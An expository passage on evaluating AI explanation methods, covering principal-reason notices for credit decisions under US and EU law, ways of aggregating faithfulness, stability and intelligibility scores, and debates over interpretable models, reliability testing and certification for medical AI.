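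The loan model from earlier sections shows how much this matters. Its cutoff is 6 points above the original reference. If each factor has only two possible values, the approved applicants closest to the cutoff score 5.5 and have one of three profiles. All three profiles include a past delinquency and recent inquiries, but none includes both a short history and high utilization.

| Reference | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
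|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference applicant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average over the three approved profiles closest to the cutoff | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The one of these that differs only in utilization | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the original reference, a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries. If the reference is instead applicants near the cutoff, the notice lists the other two factors, history and utilization. Correcting either of these would have led to approval, so the second notice is much more useful to someone who wants this loan.

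But the second notice omits the delinquency, which added 3 points, because the people who barely qualified had one too. If the delinquency was recorded by mistake, an applicant who read this notice might not get it corrected and might then have trouble with another lender. The reasons also depend heavily on the cutoff. If the lender lowered it from 6 points to 5, the closest approved applicants would have a short history and high utilization but neither of the other problems, and the reasons would switch back to delinquency and inquiries. The switch is partly justified, because lower utilization alone would no longer be enough for approval.

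### Effects that two factors share

The first notice omits utilization because the Shapley values split the 4-point joint penalty between history and utilization. Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the score more than correcting either factor listed on the notice.

The argument for splitting the penalty is that crediting all 4 points to each factor would count the same effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason for dividing the gap, but they argue that it justifies the notice only if a "principal reason" means a factor responsible for a large share of the gap. The educational purpose suggests instead that the principal reasons are the ones whose correction would help the applicant most.

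Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose the 4-point penalty applied to anyone with a short history or high utilization, and the applicant had both. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so each would get a value of zero. The notice would then omit the reasons for a penalty that added more points than the delinquency did.

Grouping history and utilization would avoid both failures, because the pair would get the full 4 points in either version of the model and come first on the list. However, Nair and colleagues group correlated factors, so a lender would have to extend their procedure to factors that interact. The notice would also be ambiguous unless the lender stated whether the applicant had to correct both factors or only one.

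### What counts as a principal reason

Whether the notice listing delinquency and inquiries is lawful depends on the meaning of "principal". If principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, the lender has complied. If they are the corrections that would matter most, the lender has left out two principal reasons, which the official interpretation forbids. The bureau's example methods do not settle this, because they compare the points for each factor, and the loan model has no separate points for history and utilization. This also makes it hard to say which other methods would give "substantially similar" results.

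A lender with this model could avoid the question by listing all four factors, which is no more than the bureau considers helpful. That would not work for a model with 87 inputs. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR expressly requires stability, so that is also largely up to the lender.

US law sets only a minimum. A creditor does not have to explain how a factor affected the decision, but it may, and it could add a sentence about the applicant's card utilization, which the two listed reasons omit. In Europe, that sentence may be closer to a requirement. A lender that gave only "past delinquency" and "recent credit inquiries" as reasons would probably fall short of the Court of Justice's standard, because the applicant could not tell that the model had used their card utilization.

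## How the components are weighed before a system is used

The law leaves most choices between explanation methods to the organizations that use them, and few methods are best at everything. A hospital may have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for explanations that patients can follow, or whether one serious fault should rule a method out.

### Three rules for combining scores

In this invented example, testers scored three explanation methods from 0 to 1. Intelligibility, or how well recipients understand the explanations, stands in for transparency.

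| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Intelligibility | Ethics | Total, equal weights | Total, half the weight on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.738 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.738 | 0.74 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. B scores higher than A when the weights are equal, but A scores higher when faithfulness gets half the weight and the other components get a sixth each. The order switches when the weight on faithfulness passes one third, so a fairly small change in weights can change which one ranks first.

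The organization could instead set a minimum score for every component. A minimum of 0.65 eliminates A for its intelligibility and B for its faithfulness, leaving only C, which did not come first under either set of weights. The result also depends on the minimum chosen, since B would pass as well at 0.60 and none would pass at 0.75.

Under a strict order of priority, the tester compares methods on the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. Method A wins if faithfulness comes first, and method B wins if intelligibility does. The drawback is that when faithfulness comes first, a lead of 0.01, which could be measurement error, outweighs any difference in intelligibility.

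Treating small differences as ties can leave no overall winner. Suppose a tester compares three methods on faithfulness first, counts differences of up to 0.15 as ties, and breaks ties by intelligibility. A beats B on faithfulness. B and C tie, and B is more intelligible. C and A also tie, and C is more intelligible, so every method loses to another. The tester can avoid this by keeping only the methods that tie with the best faithfulness score, here A and C, and then choosing the more intelligible one, which is C.

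A weighted sum makes sense when a strength can make up for a weakness. A developer looking for a bug can spend an hour on an explanation that is hard to read, so method A may be the best choice despite its score of 0.40. A patient who misunderstands an explanation, however, gains nothing from its faithfulness. Minimum scores are therefore safer when the recipient bears the consequences and cannot check the explanation, and they should rise with the stakes. They can also show that no method is good enough, whereas a weighted sum always ranks one first.

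A strict order suits cases where one component is worthless without another, as clear wording is when the explanation is false. An organization can also combine the rules, for example by setting minimums and then using a weighted sum to choose among the methods that meet them.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

A score of 0.80 for stability and a score of 0.80 for ethics are not equal amounts of anything. One common response is to rescale each component so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1:

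rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, give a formula for a weighted sum. They scored explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors on faithfulness, stability and complexity, and used the scores to combine the three into one ranking of features. Their main test of success required only that the combined ranking not be the worst on any measure.

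With equal weights, rescaling the invented scores changes the winner from B to A. The totals are now 0.75 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.28 for C. A's 0.05 lead over B in stability now counts half as much as B's 0.50 lead in intelligibility, because the original stability scores were close together.

The result also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose someone adds a weak method, D, that scores 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.35 for stability, and equals the lowest existing score on each of the other components. B then beats A by 0.88 to 0.75, although nothing about A or B has changed. A vendor could exploit this by choosing weak competitors.

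Chatterjee and colleagues also use a method called TOPSIS, which compares each candidate with two imaginary ones, one that has all the best scores and one that has all the worst:

closeness = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

With equal weights and the original three methods, TOPSIS gives B 0.64, C 0.56 and A 0.37. The same scores and weights put A first under the rescaled sum but last under TOPSIS.

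Some measures may even give better scores to worse explanations. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the effects assigned to a feature's values, then checked how often each measure rated the intact version better. Across 13 datasets, faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Measures of complexity and sparseness, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, did so only 32% and 35% of the time, worse than chance. Noise tends to exaggerate some features, which makes an explanation look more concentrated.

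Infidelity usually detected added noise, but it scored the intact explanation better than the shuffled one only 35% of the time. Simplicity may still help readers, but an organization that adds a complexity score to a total could reward errors.

### Who sets the weights

More testing cannot settle how much each component should count. Shanklin and colleagues argue that choices about measures of faithfulness need explanatory, institutional and normative reasons, and this applies at least as strongly to weighing faithfulness against clarity or fairness. For a credit notice, those reasons would come from the notice's claims about the model, the rules that govern its content and the purposes of sending it.

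The company that sells or uses a system has an interest in how the components are weighed. In the example, system A would be chosen with a weight of 0.35 on faithfulness and system B with a weight of 0.30, and each vendor could defend its preferred weight about as easily as the other. It would help to fix the weights and minimums before anyone sees the scores, and to report whether modest changes to them would alter the choice. Recipients should have a say in the minimum for intelligibility because they will have to act on the explanation.

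### Two assessments from medicine

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues use a strict sequence in XAIHealth, their framework for assessing medical AI. Testers first examine the explanation method and then ask whether users trust the system, considering law and ethics throughout. The researchers chose this order because they consider users' trust irrelevant if the explanation is unfaithful.

The researchers applied the framework to a model that looks for COVID-19 pneumonia in chest X-rays and explains its results with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The model was trained on 2,048 images from Son Espases, a Spanish hospital, and was right 80% of the time. They considered faithfulness the most important technical property but did not measure it, because they found no properly validated measure. They then measured stability, for which 0 was the best possible score and 0.1 the limit. The average was 0.082, so the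 system passed. However, the standard deviation was 0.108, so the scores for some images must have been well over the limit.

The system failed at the next stage. Two specialists rated their trust in its diagnoses and heatmaps, and the average on a measure combining their trust with the model's correctness was only 0.10 out of 1. The researchers cautiously concluded that the system was not suitable for real use. However, a strict order offers little protection when testers can skip the first item. If the specialists had liked the heatmaps, the system could have passed without anyone knowing whether the heatmaps were faithful.

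A points system can give explanation quality very little influence. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores models out of 1,020 points for use in an iron deficiency screening program. SAINT, the only model in the top eight with a documented mechanism for interpreting it, received 316 of the 330 points for clinical trustworthiness, while the other seven received 297 each. That 19-point advantage is less than 2% of the maximum total, and SAINT lost it on other criteria, partly because it scored poorly for scalability.

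The framework recommended two other models, TabPFN 2.5 and TabICL, which tied at 966 points. If the program had required at least 300 points for clinical trustworthiness, SAINT would have been the only one of the eight left.

### Using interpretable models instead

Some critics think that high-stakes systems should not depend on post-hoc explanations at all, however well they score. Rudin would use models that people can read directly. Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems, in which they add a few points for age, symptoms or test results, and an algorithm can build such models from data. It can look for the model that minimizes:

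share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size can be the number of conditions in the model, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This is another weighted sum, but it trades accuracy against readability in the model itself.

Short models also reduce clerical mistakes. If people enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five items. A doctor who can see what a score leaves out also knows what to add from the patient's history. The main drawback is that building a good readable model takes expertise and computing time. Rudin argues that in high-stakes uses, this effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model.

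The most serious objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer compared black boxes with a model that adds up one readable curve for each feature. On average, the black boxes ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the readable model. A predictor built only from the black boxes' SHAP explanations reached 89.5%. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the readable model.

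Rudin can reasonably reply that the comparison used fixed datasets, so no one could correct the data after reading a model, as her team did in New York. The readable model in the study also could not represent interactions between features, which a short list of rules can do. The SHAP-based predictor reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, so an individual explanation could still be far off. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their numbers do not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

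The objection is stronger for scans and genetic data. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), like Rudin, favors models that are interpretable by design but concedes that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data. If a black box finds more cancers than any interpretable model, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths.

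Rudin's proposed rule would allow that black box, because it bans black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. It is harder to decide who must show that such a model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organization deploying a black box must prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions. But a hospital can show only that its own attempts to build such a model failed, which does not prove that nobody else could build one.

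Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This seems more workable. It would make developers try an interpretable model and let a hospital judge whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

### Relying on tested reliability

Others argue that doctors do not need to know how a system works if good evidence shows that it works. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments such as aspirin without knowing their mechanisms. Durán and Pozzi add that explanations lead to a regress. A hospital that uses one method to explain a model needs grounds to trust that method, and if it uses a second method to check the first, it needs grounds to trust the second as well.

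An alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if it consistently produces scientifically valid ones more often than not. Evidence of this reliability comes from technical testing, the system's fit with established scientific knowledge and practice, and scrutiny by the wider research community.

For example, a system from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients. The debate improved the recommendation without anyone examining the system's internal workings.

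Durán and Pozzi themselves raise the difficult objection that a system can tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy and still count as reliable. It is unclear whether doctors should go on using such a system. Being right more often than not is far too low a standard for a cancer test, but a reliabilist can set a higher one, with separate limits for missed cancers and false alarms and for each group of patients. Any standard short of perfection would still allow some missed cancers, and explanations would not prevent them all either.

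Their other objection, which they call "the tyranny of the few", is that a hospital may have only a few kinds of evidence, which then carry too much weight. For example, Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. This shortcut could have improved the network's results in tests on images from the same hospitals, but a change of equipment could have made it much less accurate.

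Durán and Pozzi reply that their sources of evidence are independent, so a weakness in one need not affect the rest. That helps only if the hospital has several sources. Rudin thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem with the word "portable". This suggests a reasonable compromise in which developers use explanations to look for faults and testing to confirm them, while doctors rely on the test results.

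### Certification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues want institutions to do the testing. Experts in each field would develop standard tests, review systems in panels, certify how well they perform under controlled conditions and keep records of their accuracy in different settings. Patients would then rely on the outputs through doctors they already trust. Afroogh and colleagues compare such systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which clinical testing showed to be effective and which people have used safely for decades, although scientists do not fully understand how it works.

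The comparison supports the claim that a mechanism need not be known, but an AI system is less constant than a drug. Every acetaminophen tablet contains the same molecule, while a developer can update a model overnight and a new scanner can change its inputs. Afroogh and colleagues themselves mention a sepsis-prediction model that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. Certification in one hospital would be weak evidence of how well such a model performs in another with different routines.

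One possible reply is that certification should continue after approval, and the plan does include records of accuracy across settings. This reply is sound if a major update or a new scanner triggers new tests. Certification would then be more like regular aircraft inspections than one-time drug approval.

They also consider whether experts could certify the explanations. They argue that if an explanation misrepresents the model, expert approval only creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a strong argument against simplified copies of a whole model, but a weaker one against a mark that a radiologist can check on the scan itself.

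Certification is a better substitute for explanation in medicine than in lending. When a certified system gives a surprising result, a doctor can order another test or ask a colleague. A certificate that a model is accurate on average does not help a loan applicant find a mistake in their file.

### What medical regulators ask for

Medical regulators are closer to the reliability and certification views than to Rudin's. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend communicating a device's intended use, development and performance, but its logic only "when available".

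Under US law, explanation helps determine which software the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify for this exemption, however good its explanations are.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software, to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". In 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as August 2028 for medical devices.

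None of these documents sets a minimum score for the faithfulness of a heatmap. That is understandable while researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, but it means a hospital should not assume that a device's approval covers its explanations.

Relying on performance instead requires records that outsiders can examine, and these are often incomplete. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) cites a 2024 study of medical AI products with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. The study found significant gaps in the products' documentation and called for stricter legal requirements. A hospital that buys a product with such gaps may be unable to tell whether the developer tested it on patients like the hospital's own.
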